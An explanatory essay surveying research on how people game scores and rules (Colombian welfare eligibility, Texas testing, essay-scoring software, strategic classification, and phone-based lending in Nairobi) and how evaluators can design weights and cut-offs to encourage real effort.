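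Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined records for about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. In the early years, many residents thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply before mayoral elections, which was opportunistic but not necessarily corrupt. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more families scored just below the eligibility cutoff of 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

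Officials could tell from the formula which answers would bring a family under the line. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded scores, so most of the manipulation must have happened in the answers and not in the final number. They also looked for groups of families with almost identical answers in the same municipality and month, and found about 415,000 suspicious individuals. Of these, 97% were below the line, compared with about half of the people in a national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. In one municipality, some 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods were recorded as interviewed on a single day, all with a score of 31.

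Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations. They worked through the formula's roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that it doesn't bunch scores at 47. Poverty from Colombia's 1999 recession would not produce a sudden drop in the number of scores exactly at the eligibility line. The best check came from national household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, which worked much like an audit test because the answers didn't affect anyone's benefits. The distribution of scores calculated from those answers was smooth at 47 in all three years.

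The motive seems to have been partly political. The jump was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral election was closer, but only among interviews conducted in the six months before the next election. It was slightly smaller where more people read newspapers or there were more community organisations, though these associations were weak.

By a rough calculation, about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. This cost around 7% of the health and social security budget. Some of those people may have been in real need but wrongly excluded by the formula, in which case the manipulation did some good. The timing is also imperfect evidence that publishing the formula caused the cheating. Over the same years, residents were learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview, which gave politicians a new reason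 to cheat at about the time the formula made it easier.

The Colombian evidence suggests that mainly officials manipulated scores, but families can do so too. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) document households bunching at the cut-off of a national welfare score in the country of Georgia and study how they changed their scores to get there.

### Software that marks essays

An automatic essay marker resembles the rubric that Ben exploited, since it has to rely on text features that a computer can measure. It is easier to audit than a school system, because people can read the same essays. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, told writing experts in detail how the essay-scoring program e-rater worked and invited them to write essays that it would score too high or too low. Two trained readers marked the same essays for comparison. The experts were better at getting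 scores that were too high than too low. One successful approach was repetition, much like Ben's.

This study shows what an informed writer can do, but not how often students try it. The writers were experts who had accepted a challenge, and the program is now very old. In the school studies, it is unclear whether the two measures cover the same thing, but here the software and the readers judged the same writing.

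### Gains that another test confirmed

Some of the improvement in Texas was real. Fourth-grade maths scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than they did nationally, although TAAS scores rose even more. Carnoy (2000) notes that Texas and North Carolina had made the largest average NAEP gains of any states since 1990.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the argument that followed when two teams at the research organisation RAND published seemingly opposite verdicts on Texas in 2000. One team praised the state's NAEP gains. The other was Klein's, whose paper came out two weeks before the presidential election. The disagreement looks smaller if we separate how much pupils improved from how much their official scores exaggerated the improvement. The fourth-grade maths results suggest that pupils improved a good deal and that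 the official scores still overstated their progress.

It is harder to say whether the accountability system caused the real part of the gains, because the NAEP maths gains run from 1992, two years before Texas had fully introduced its testing programme. Results elsewhere were mixed. ASCD's *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Student Motivation and Learning* (2003) reports that high-stakes testing policies did not increase learning on four independent measures of achievement.

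No Child Left Behind later allowed a better comparison. Because each state set its own requirements, a school on the edge of failing in one state would have been quite safe, or certain to fail, in another, so researchers could compare similar schools under different amounts of pressure. In national samples, more pressure either increased pupils' gains in low-stakes reading, maths and science exams or had no effect on them. More pressure also led untenured teachers in the tested grades to work longer hours than their peers, and working harder is one of the few kinds of test preparation that Koretz broadly accepts.

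## Can the weights in a grade make studying the best strategy?

Pressure to raise scores made some American teachers work longer hours and led others to drill for the test. Both raise scores, and an official who sees only the results can't easily tell which produced them. But the official chooses what earns points, and a good choice might reward useful effort more than tricks.

Steven Kerr's classic paper *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* describes this problem. A teacher who rewards marks while hoping that students will study is one example, though this isn't always folly, since plenty of students do study to get marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan, who cite Kerr for his detailed list of cases, work out when rewarding A can bring about B.

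### One week and two marks

In this model, a student divides a fixed budget of effort, such as the last week of term, between several actions. The teacher can't see the actions, only the features they affect, and she announces in advance a rule that turns those features into a grade. The student cares only about the grade, so he divides his effort to get the highest one he can.

Their classroom example has two features, a test mark and a homework mark, and three actions. Cheating on the test raises only the test mark, copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark, and studying raises both. Suppose a unit of effort adds 3 points to the affected mark when spent on either trick, and 2 points to each mark when spent on studying. Each trick then raises its own mark faster than studying does.

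The grade is a weighted average of the two marks. Studying adds 2 points to the grade whatever the weights are, because it adds 2 to both marks. What the tricks add depends on the weights:

| Weight on the test | Studying | Cheating on the test | Copying homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

If the test and the homework count equally, the student does best by studying all week. If the test counts for 80%, he does best by spending all week on ways to cheat on it. A teacher might well choose 80% because she trusts the test more than the homework, but that choice would make the test less reliable.

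Studying is the best strategy whenever the test's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, studying ties with one of the tricks. Kleinberg and Raghavan count a tie as a success for the teacher, though a real student might choose the trick.

The same logic applies to a review site such as Yelp, which can rank restaurants by their ratings and by how many people visit. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but improving the restaurant raises both numbers. So a site that balances the two measures gives restaurants more reason to improve than one that relies on either alone.

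### When no weights work

Now suppose each trick adds 5 points per unit. With equal weights, cheating and copying each add 2.5 points to the weighted grade, so both beat studying. Moving weight away from one trick only makes the other more attractive.

A more complicated grading formula doesn't make studying the best strategy either. One unit of effort spent studying adds 2 points to both the test mark and the homework mark. The student can gain the same points with 0.8 units, by spending 0.4 on cheating on the test and 0.4 on copying the homework. He can use the remaining 0.2 units to raise his marks further, so he will cheat and copy instead of studying under any rule that rewards higher marks.

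When the tricks add only 3 points, the same swap takes 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 units of effort, more than the one unit of studying it replaces. In general, the teacher has to find the mix of actions that takes the least effort while leaving every feature at least as high as a unit of studying would. If that mix takes a full unit of effort, some set of weights makes studying a best response. If it takes less, no *monotone* rule can get the student to study. A monotone rule never lowers a grade because a feature went up, and always leaves at least one feature that can raise the grade.

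Simple weights are enough, which is surprising because a teacher could use far more elaborate rules. The reason is easiest to see on a graph with the test mark along the bottom and the homework mark up the side. When each trick adds 3 points, one unit of effort takes the student to (3, 0) if he cheats, (0, 3) if he copies and (2, 2) if he studies. If he splits the unit between cheating and copying, he can reach any point on the straight line between (3, 0) and (0, 3), such as (1.5, 1.5).

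Studying lies beyond that line, so we can draw a second straight line through (2, 2) that has every point the student can reach on or below it. The slope of this second line gives the teacher her weights. When the tricks add 5 points, the line between them passes through (2.5, 2.5), which beats studying on both marks, so every monotone rule gives a higher grade to that mix of tricks. A curved rule can't make studying the best strategy where weights fail, because a student who can split his effort freely can also reach every point on the line between any two points he can reach. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this for any number of actions and features.

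Adding another mark can also make studying the best strategy, but only if each mark needs its own trick. Suppose a unit of effort on a trick adds 5 points to one mark, while a unit of studying adds 2 points to every mark. If the teacher introduces an oral exam as a third mark, replacing a unit of studying takes 0.4 units of each of three tricks, or 1.2 units altogether. With equal weights, a unit of studying then adds 2 points to the grade and a unit of any trick adds about 1.7, so studying is again the best strategy. But if a friend can supply answers to all three assessments, and a unit of effort spent getting them adds 3 points to every mark, no weights will make studying worthwhile.

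Effort often has diminishing returns, so each extra hour adds fewer points than the last. This changes which weights make studying the best strategy, but not whether such weights exist. Suppose that, in the earlier example where tricks add 3 points, the test mark rises only with the square root of what it would have been, while the homework mark stays the same. For a student with one unit of effort, studying is now best if the test's weight is between about 0.59 and 0.85. With equal weights, which worked before, he would spend part of the week copying.

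A teacher may also be able to get students to do either of two kinds of work, but not both at once. Suppose each unit of effort adds 3 points to the test mark if spent reading, 3 to the homework mark if spent practising problems, and 2 to both marks if spent on some trick. A student who divides one unit equally between reading and practice gains 1.5 points on each mark, but could gain the same with only 0.75 units of the trick, so no grading rule can make the even split the best choice. The teacher can get the student to read by putting more than two-thirds of the weight on the test, or to practise by putting more than two-thirds on the homework. Kleinberg and Raghavan build large problems from small conflicts like this one to show that finding the best achievable mix of activities can be computationally very hard.

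### Valued work that nobody measures

Some of what a teacher values may not affect any mark. If class discussion makes pupils more curious but changes neither their test marks nor their homework, a pupil can skip it without losing a point. So no grading rule in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model can get a pupil to join in.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study this problem with employees instead of students. They start from a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents expected this would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and pupils' writing and speaking in favor of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

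In their model, a teacher gets a fixed wage plus a bonus for each point of measured performance, and decides how much effort to put into each kind of teaching. Unlike the student with one week, the teacher will do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay. The school can therefore lose that work by setting the bonus for measured performance too high.

If test scores measure the teaching of basic skills exactly, the best bonus equals the value of an extra hour of that teaching minus the value of whatever the hour displaces. Suppose an hour of basic teaching and an hour of discussion are each worth 10 to the school. If an extra hour of basic teaching displaces half an hour of discussion, the best bonus is 10 − 5 = 5. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, so that the extra hour leads to half an hour more discussion, the best bonus is 10 + 5 = 15.

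If an hour of discussion is worth 30, the formula gives 10 − 15 = −5, so the school would want to fine teachers for good test scores. But if teachers can freely lower the scores, a fine won't work and the best bonus is zero, even though basic skills are valuable and the test measures them perfectly. When scores also depend on luck, a bonus makes teachers' pay less predictable. If teachers dislike that risk, the best bonus moves closer to zero.

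In the starkest example, a homeowner hires a builder to renovate her house. She can check whether he finishes on time but can't measure his courtesy or attention to detail. If he is happy to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them, she can ask for a sensible mix of speed and care. But if she offers any bonus for speed, however small, he puts every hour into speed. If a renovation done without care is worthless, a fixed wage is the best contract, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

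"However small" is an exaggeration because it assumes the builder is indifferent. A builder who takes pride in careful work will give up some income to keep doing it, and so will many teachers. The Chicago results also look milder than this extreme case, since scores in science and social studies rose even though they carried no stakes. They might have risen more without the pressure on the other subjects, but teachers clearly didn't abandon everything without stakes.

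Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from real contracts. Rewards for finishing on time are common in commercial construction contracts but rare in home renovation contracts, even though renovation delays are common and can be very disruptive. They think this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality, which makes it safer for them to reward speed. They admit another plausible explanation is that homeowners often change their plans, which would cancel the clause.

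Holmstrom and Milgrom find a similar pattern in fast food. At the time, firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Managers of the company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees paid the company at most 10% of sales and kept what was left after costs. They argue that a strong bonus would tempt a manager to neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure, whereas a franchisee owns that value and so has a reason to protect it. The pattern fits their theory well, though the two jobs probably also attract different people.

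An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it directly or by making competing tasks less attractive. Besides weakening rewards, the employer can divide the work differently. For example, a school can give one teacher the basic skills and a bonus based on test scores, and another teacher higher-level thinking and a fixed salary. The second teacher then has no bonus to gain by cutting discussion short. This helps only if the two kinds of teaching can be separated, and a good history lesson may involve both at once.

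The two models differ on whether the size of a reward matters. For the student with one week, doubling every weight changes nothing, because he already puts all his effort into the grade. For the teacher, raising the bonus can make things worse, because it competes with her own reasons for doing unmeasured work. Real students are probably somewhere in between. Making the grade matter less may give a student who is curious about the subject more room to follow that curiosity, but a student with no interest in it may just do less work.

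### What the teacher has to know

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the teacher knows how many points each action adds. This is a demanding assumption, because those numbers can change without her noticing. Suppose she uses equal weights, both tricks add 3 points per unit, and a new website makes copying easier, so that it adds 5. A unit of copying now raises the grade by 2.5 points and a unit of studying still raises it by 2, so her students start copying. If she learns about the website, she can get them to study again by putting between 60% and 67% of the weight on the test. If copying adds 7 points, no weights make studying the best strategy.

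A teacher who isn't sure whether copying adds 3 points or 5 can put 65% on the test, which works in both cases. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of research on people who adapt to scoring rules, describes a similar approach by Elan Rosenfeld and Nir Rosenfeld. They study an evaluator who doesn't know what it costs people to game a pass/fail rule. If the evaluator guesses a single cost and designs the rule around it, there is no useful guarantee unless the guess is exactly right. They propose considering a range of possible costs and choosing the rule whose worst result is the least bad.

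The student in the model also calculates perfectly. Podimata reports that standard methods for pass/fail rules can fail when people don't respond exactly as the theory assumes, and that some recent work studies people who misjudge how much each feature counts. A student who wrongly believes that the test counts for 80% will cheat on it even if the true weight is 50%. Well-chosen weights therefore help little unless students know and believe them.

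Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that a student who can work as long as he likes, but finds each hour a burden, behaves like a student with some fixed budget of effort. The size of that budget doesn't affect whether weights can make studying the best choice, but if returns to effort diminish, it can affect which weights do.

The model's more questionable assumption is that students care only about the grade. Many students enjoy learning and would feel bad about cheating, so they may study even when the weights favour cheating. A cheat may also get caught. If each trick adds 5 points but the teacher catches half the attempts and cancels the gain, the average gain is only 2.5 points, and equal weights again make studying the best strategy for a student who doesn't mind the gamble. The model is therefore pessimistic about the typical student, though a teacher designing a grade may reasonably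 worry most about the students it does describe.

### Students with different tricks

So far we have assumed that all students are alike. *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* (Alon, Dobson and colleagues, 2020) covers the case where students differ but the teacher must grade them all by the same rule. One example has two students, whom we can call Cara and Dan. Cara can cheat only on the homework and Dan only on the test, and a unit of effort spent cheating adds 9 points to that mark. A unit spent studying adds 4 points to the mark the student can't fake and some other number of points to the mark they can.

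If that other number is 6, equal weights make studying the best strategy. When each mark counts once, studying adds 4 + 6 = 10 points for either student, and cheating adds 9.

If studying gives each student 4 on both marks, no weights work. Cara stays honest only if the test counts at least 1.25 times as much as the homework, and Dan only if the homework counts at least 1.25 times as much as the test. But the teacher can succeed by basing the grade on whichever mark is lower, because time spent cheating reduces the mark that the student can't fake. This resembles a course in which students have to pass both the exam and the coursework. With only one student, such a rule could never succeed where weights failed.

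If the other number is 1, no monotone rule can keep both students honest. Studying all week earns Cara 4 on the test and 1 on the homework, while Dan gets 1 and 4. If Cara studies for half the week and cheats for the other half, she gets 2 and 5, which beats honest Dan on both marks, so any monotone rule must give her a higher grade than his. To keep Cara honest, the rule must grade her honest work at least as high as her half-cheated week, and therefore higher than Dan's honest work. But Dan can beat honest Cara on both marks by splitting his week the same way, so keeping him honest requires grading his honest work higher than hers, and no rule can do both.

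Alon and colleagues generalize this argument into a test. One student can *imitate* another if some forbidden action lets them at least match everything the other achieves honestly. The imitator's honest work must then earn at least as high a grade as the other student's honest work, and a strictly higher grade if the imitator can do strictly better. A successful rule exists exactly when the teacher can rank the students in a way that meets all these requirements. She can't do this if the requirements form a loop that includes a strict one, as with Cara and Dan.

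The teacher could avoid the problem by grading Cara only on the test and Dan only on the homework. Alon and colleagues rule this out because fairness requires one rule for everyone, and most schools would agree. But there may be no single rule under which two students both study, even if each would study under a separate rule.

Alon and colleagues construct classes of any size in which no choice of weights gets more than one student to study, but a more complicated rule gets everyone to. Roughly, the teacher ranks the features and sets the same standard for each, and a student's grade depends on the highest-ranked feature on which they meet that standard.

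However, such rules can be harder to find. When no rule works for everyone, a teacher may want to get as many students as possible to study. If the number of marks is fixed, a computer can quickly find the weights that do this. If the teacher allows any monotone rule, the problem is NP-complete even with two marks, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This would hardly matter for a class of thirty pupils who fall into a few types, but it could matter for an online course with thousands of students who all differ.

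Pass/fail decisions are also difficult because the evaluator can't give a slightly higher grade for slightly better work. Ahmadi and colleagues imagine a school that offers several routes to a diploma. Each student takes the easiest route available to them, and some routes would qualify one student for work but let another pass by gaming. The school wants as many qualified graduates as possible and no unqualified ones.

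If the school knows how hard each route is for every student, it can start with all the routes and check which one each student would take. It then removes any route that a student would take and pass without becoming qualified. This loses nothing, because the route would still be that student's easiest in any shorter list that included it. Students who would have taken the removed route move to their next-easiest one, and the school repeats the check until nobody passes unqualified. Ahmadi and colleagues show that finding the best set of routes becomes computationally hard if the school will accept a limited number of unqualified graduates in return for more qualified ones.

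Ahmadi and colleagues describe how Harris, Heidari and Wu extended Kleinberg and Raghavan's model so that real improvement carries over from one round to the next but the effects of gaming don't. This lets the evaluator encourage a wider range of good behaviour. Suppose each trick adds 5 points, the two marks count equally, and whatever a student learns in the first term raises the marks by the same amount in the second. A unit of studying in the first term then adds 2 points to the grade in each term, or 4 in total, while a unit of either trick adds 2.5 points once. Studying is therefore the better strategy in the first term, although it wouldn't be in a one-term course. In the last term, the tricks add more than studying again because there is no later term for the learning to carry over to.

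Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem establishes when weights can make studying the best strategy for a single student, or a class of identical ones, provided the teacher knows how much each action adds to the marks. Alon and colleagues have established which versions of the problem a computer can solve quickly when students differ, and others have studied variations such as different starting points. Podimata's survey lists many such extensions, but she writes that the field still has to find a concrete setting where people can apply its results and test its rules against alternatives. According to the theory, studying should count towards several marks and each trick should help with only one. To choose actual weights, a teacher would still need to find out how easily her own students can cheat.

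## How much can a score reveal when everyone responds to the rule?

A teacher who can't stop her students from cheating may still be able to tell who is good, as long as she can predict how much they will cheat. If everyone adds ten marks by tricks, she can raise the pass mark by ten, and nobody who should have failed will pass because of the tricks.

### Raising the pass mark

*Strategic Classification*, by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues, models this idea as a game. An evaluator, called Jury, publishes a pass/fail rule and must stick to it. A student, called Contestant, reads the rule and can then alter the features it uses, though doing so takes effort. Jury wants to pass exactly the students who were qualified before altering anything, and Contestant wants to pass without too much effort. Altering a feature never makes a student more qualified, so the game covers gaming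 but not studying.

Suppose a class has 100 students whose honest marks run from 1 to 100, one student at each mark, and those with 51 or more are qualified. Passing is worth 2 to every student, and each faked mark takes away 0.2. Faking ten marks would leave no gain, so a student will fake at most nine. If the pass mark is 51, the nine unqualified students on 42 to 50 fake enough marks to pass. If the teacher raises it to 60, the student on 51 can still pass by faking nine marks, but the student on 50 would need ten and doesn't try. The teacher now passes all the qualified students and nobody else, and the only students who still fake are the qualified ones on 51 to 59.

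*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), which also uses test scores as its example, points out that in a game like this, a pass mark below the true cut-off only hurts the evaluator. But the teacher may not be able to raise the pass mark far enough. If each faked mark cost only 0.025, students could fake up to 79 of them, and she would need a pass mark of 130 on a test marked out of 100. Even with a pass mark of 100, everyone with a true score of 21 or more would pass.

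Most real decisions use several features. The main result of Hardt and colleagues covers costs they call *separable*, meaning that every possible application has a price and an applicant pays only the difference between the old and new prices. A household with 50 books that wants to look like one with 100 pays for 50 books. Two applications with the same price are interchangeable, because anyone who has one can switch to the other for nothing. Who gets in therefore depends only on the price of the cheapest application that passes, since everyone whose own application is priced less than 2 below it will switch to it. So the evaluator loses nothing by using a single cut-off on price.

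To find that cut-off, the algorithm uses past cases in which the evaluator knows who was qualified. It tries every cut-off that would change the results, works out who would pass after faking, and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. With enough cases, this gets as close as the evaluator likes to the best result any rule could achieve. It works even if the true line between qualified and unqualified people is too intricate for an efficient algorithm to learn, because faking blurs the intricate parts. The best achievable result can still be poor, though. If the difficulty of producing an application has little to do with quality, every cut-off based on that difficulty will sort people badly.

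The problem gets harder when students can choose between several tricks, each with its own formula for how much effort a change takes. The algorithm then needs a cut-off for each formula and has to check the combinations, about a billion with 1,000 past cases and three formulas. Hardt and colleagues prove that if effort doesn't follow any such structure, just getting close to the best rule is computationally hard (NP-hard), even if the evaluator already knows who is qualified.

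The researchers also tested the method on 7,076 short tips about local places from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half of the tips were spam. They picked 15 features and gave each a rough rating for how much changing it would hurt the spammer. Adding words hurts little, for example, but removing a web address hurts a lot, because the address may be the whole point of the message. Their classifier beat a standard one that ignored gaming, even when spammers adapted only a little and even when the researchers deliberately gave it the wrong ratings. A hybrid that used the standard classifier's output as an extra feature often struck a better balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming.

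In this test, the researchers calculated how spammers would respond rather than observing real ones, and they call their own cost figures "rather arbitrary". The method evidently tolerates some mistakes about costs, but only a test with real spammers would show whether they respond roughly as calculated.

### Who pays for the higher pass mark

The teacher with the pass mark of 60 has a perfect result, but nine qualified students had to fake marks to get what they deserved. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the *social burden*. They define it as the average amount that a qualified person would have to spend in order to pass. In the class of 100, the teacher's choices look like this:

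| Pass mark | Unqualified students who pass | Total cost to the 50 qualified students |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 9 | 0 |
| 55 | 5 | 2 |
| 60 | 0 | 9 |

At a pass mark of 60, the social burden averages 9/50 = 0.18 per qualified student, which is small compared with the 2 that passing is worth. But 41 of the qualified students bear no burden, while the one on 51 bears 1.8 and is left with a net benefit of only 0.2.

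Milli and colleagues prove that the trade-off is unavoidable under fairly mild assumptions, mainly that looking more qualified always takes more effort or money and looking less qualified takes none. Any rule that sorts people more accurately than the rule that ignores gaming also imposes a larger burden. They criticise earlier work for mostly considering the two extremes, and argue that many institutions should choose something in between. In the table, raising the pass mark from 51 to 55 keeps out four unqualified students at a burden of 0.5 each, while raising it further to 60 keeps out five more at 1.4 each. One of their examples is an aid organisation after a natural disaster, where the people who qualify for help are the least able to pay for proof, but every false claim uses up supplies that somebody else needs. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a way to set this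 balance while training a classifier, by penalising social harm as well as mistakes.

A higher pass mark does more damage if students are worse at faking than the theory assumes. If the teacher raises the mark to 60 before anyone has learned to fake, the nine qualified students who score 51 to 59 fail. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest raising it gradually as people work out the rule. Some self-published romance authors did this by using private chat groups to swap tips on how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

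People may now learn faster than that by asking a language model. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) compares advice from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on how to get a better decision with the response that theory predicts. In most of its settings, following the advice would have raised scores about as much as following the theory, although the models didn't have the exact scoring formula. The advice sometimes called for more effort than the result was worth.

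The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose one group of students pays 0.4 for each faked mark because they can't afford the tutor who makes faking cheaper. At a pass mark of 55, they need to spend 4, while better-off students need to spend 2. At 60, the amounts are 18 and 9, so the gap grows from 2 to 9. Milli and colleagues show that this kind of gap always widens or stays the same as the pass mark rises. Under slightly stronger assumptions, it also widens when both groups face the same costs but qualified people in one group start with lower scores.

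They found the second pattern in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. They assumed that each extra point costs everybody the same and calculated how much more a creditworthy black borrower would have to spend, on average, to reach a given cut-off. The gap grew with the cut-off at every cost per point they tried. Because they had to assume the costs, the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size.

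### When some students fake better than others

The students who pay 0.4 per mark also prevent the teacher from sorting everyone correctly. They will fake at most four marks, so at a pass mark of 60, those on 51 to 55 fail although they are qualified. A pass mark of 55 would sort this group correctly, but it would also pass the better-off students on 46 to 50, who are unqualified. No single pass mark works for both groups, and the teacher may not know which group a student belongs to.

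*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this difficulty. Each person has a natural score, which they would get without gaming, and a gaming ability, which determines how much they add to it. A score of 60 might come from a student with a natural score of 58 who added 2, or from one with a natural score of 50 who added 10. Frankel and Kartik call such information *muddled*. Their earlier paper, *Muddled Information*, gives general conditions under which stronger incentives to game make a person's behaviour less informative.

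A score can stay informative even when everyone games it. If every student gains ten marks, the evaluator can subtract ten. If better students find it easier to raise their scores, the gaps between students may widen, and the evaluator can still infer each student's quality from their score. Economists have known this since Michael Spence's 1973 work on signalling. Scores lose information when students differ in gaming ability in ways that the scores don't reveal.

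### Giving the score less weight than it seems to deserve

When gaming muddles scores, an evaluator can reduce the incentive to game by making each point count for less. Suppose a college rates each applicant, and the rating decides the size of a scholarship. The college wants the rating to equal the applicant's true quality, so it multiplies the test score by a weight, w, and subtracts a constant to allow for average faking. An applicant who fakes b points gains w × b and gives up b²/(2 × gaming ability), so the best amount to fake is w × gaming ability.

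Suppose two equally good applicants have gaming abilities of 1 and 3. At full weight, they fake 1 and 3 points, so their ratings differ by 2 when they should be equal. At half weight, they fake 0.5 and 1.5 points, so their scores differ by 1 and their ratings by 0.5. Halving the weight removes three-quarters of the unfair gap, because applicants fake half as much and each faked point counts half as much. But an applicant who really is one point better than another now gets a rating only half a point higher.

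If quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error in the ratings is (1 − w)² + w⁴. The first term comes from shrinking real differences in quality, and the second comes from gaming.

| Weight on the score | Error from shrinking real differences | Error from faking | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the test) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
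| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 (trust it fully) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Trusting the test fully is as bad as giving every applicant the same rating. A college that gave the test full weight would soon notice that the scores predicted less than they used to, and its statisticians would lower the weight to 0.5 to account for the faking. Applicants would then fake less, making the scores more reliable, so the next estimate would be 0.8, followed by 0.61 and 0.73. The estimates would settle at about 0.68, where the weight is statistically correct for the scores applicants get when they respond to it.

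Frankel and Kartik prove that the college can do better than that by committing to a lower weight. Because 0.68 is the best weight for the existing scores, lowering it slightly has almost no effect on how well the college uses them. The lower weight also reduces faking, which makes the scores more informative. In this example, the gains outweigh the losses until the weight reaches about 0.59.

The lower weight is hard to stick to. Once applicants have responded to a weight of 0.59, their scores are informative enough to justify a weight of 0.74, and switching at that point would cut the error from 0.29 to 0.26. But if applicants expect the switch, they will fake more, and the college will end up moving back towards 0.68. So the college has to publish the lower weight and keep to it, even though it can see that the scores contain information it isn't using.

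Commitment helps only modestly here. Allowing for gaming cuts the error from 1 to 0.32, and commitment cuts it by only another 0.03. But commitment also reduces what applicants spend on faking by about a quarter, so the college gains accuracy while lowering the burden, which the teacher with a pass mark couldn't do. Commitment can matter far more when weak candidates are the best fakers, as might happen if sellers who buy fake reviews also cut corners on their products. Frankel and Kartik show an extreme case in which the statistically correct weight is almost worthless, while the best committed weight sorts people almost perfectly.

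Competition makes it difficult to commit to giving scores less weight. A dominant search engine like Google can pay less attention to features that websites manipulate, and websites will then manipulate them less. But a single college among hundreds has little effect on how hard applicants prepare for a national test. If it gives test scores less weight than their accuracy justifies, it admits worse students than its rivals do and barely reduces faking. Each college therefore gives the scores full weight, and admissions become less accurate everywhere. Frankel and Kartik suggest that government intervention or collusion among colleges could improve matters.

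Their advice depends on what the evaluator wants. A college may value gaming ability, since being good at preparing for tests may help a student later on. In the worked example, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of the target, the college should give the score more weight than is statistically correct. The same can be true if the college wants to encourage the effort itself. Frankel and Kartik consider only rules that multiply the score by a fixed weight, and leave more complicated rules to future research.

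### Combining features and adding noise

When a score combines several features, the natural extension is to cut the weight most on those that are easiest to fake. Frankel and Kartik give credit scores as an example. If borrowers can easily change how much credit they use this month but not how long they have had it, the length of their history should count for relatively more than it would in a purely statistical formula.

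They also describe related work by the economist Ian Ball on how to combine several manipulable features into one score. In his main case, one party designs the score and another makes the decision, as when a credit bureau scores applicants and a bank decides on their loans. The bureau can commit to a scoring rule, but the bank will use the score in whatever way suits it best. Combining the features can help because a bank that sees only the total can't restore the weight on the one feature it would like to count for more. Ball also finds that when an evaluator can commit to the decision itself, under certain conditions the best rule responds less to every feature than the statistically correct one does.

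Sometimes people can pay to falsify a test result. Frankel and Kartik cite a paper by Perez-Richet and Skreta on the benefits of noisy tests when people can manipulate them. A simple example shows how noise can help. Suppose half the candidates are good, passing is worth 2, and a bad candidate can pay 1.5 to look exactly like a good one. If the test passes everyone who looks good, every bad candidate pays and the test reveals nothing. If it passes only 70% of those who look good, paying 1.5 brings an average gain of 1.4, so the bad candidates stop. The test then passes no bad candidates but fails 30% of the good ones, so 15% of its results are wrong, down from half. The good candidates who fail may reasonably object that they are failing because other people would cheat.

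### Paying people to fool an app

All of these remedies require the evaluator to know how easily people can fake each feature. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured this by paying people in Nairobi to fake features. Lending apps there already based loan decisions on how people used their phones. By one estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan from such an app, and borrowers had started to learn which habits raised their limits.

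The researchers' method addresses a problem close to the college's, but with many features. They assume that each person shifts a behaviour in proportion to its weight in the formula and in inverse proportion to how hard it is to change. They then choose the weights that will predict best after everyone has shifted, even though those weights fit the original data less well.

In a simulated example chosen to make standard methods look bad, the one of three behaviours that best predicted the outcome was also the easiest to fake. An ordinary regression put nearly all its weight on that behaviour. Its squared error was 0.27 while people behaved naturally and 3,961 once they responded to the rule. The robust formula had a larger error in the natural data, 9.2, but only 1.9 once people responded.

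Updating the ordinary formula after each response, as companies commonly do, took around a thousand rounds to get almost as good a result, and the early rounds were terrible. The robust formula also worked fairly well with bad information. Its error was 10.8 when it was based on the assumption that faking was twice as hard as it really was, and ignored how faking one behaviour affects another.

For the field experiment, the team recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and built an app that recorded how they used their phones but not what they said or wrote. In some weeks participants got no incentive, so the app recorded their natural behaviour. In others it offered them money to change one habit, such as 3 shillings for every text sent, up to 250 shillings. The researchers also ran focus groups to find the easiest ways to change each behaviour, and discussed these with every participant because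 real borrowers would eventually discover them.

Some behaviours were much easier to change than others. Each cent of reward per text led people to send about 25 more texts, while each cent per person called during working hours led them to call only about 0.5 more people. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, which depend on other people, and simple averages were easier to change than measures of how much a habit varies.

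People also differed in how easily they could game the rule. Participants who reported good technical skills found gaming about 10% easier than the others. Including differences that the survey didn't explain, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th. This is direct evidence of the variation in gaming ability that muddles a score, at least among people in Nairobi who agreed to install the app.

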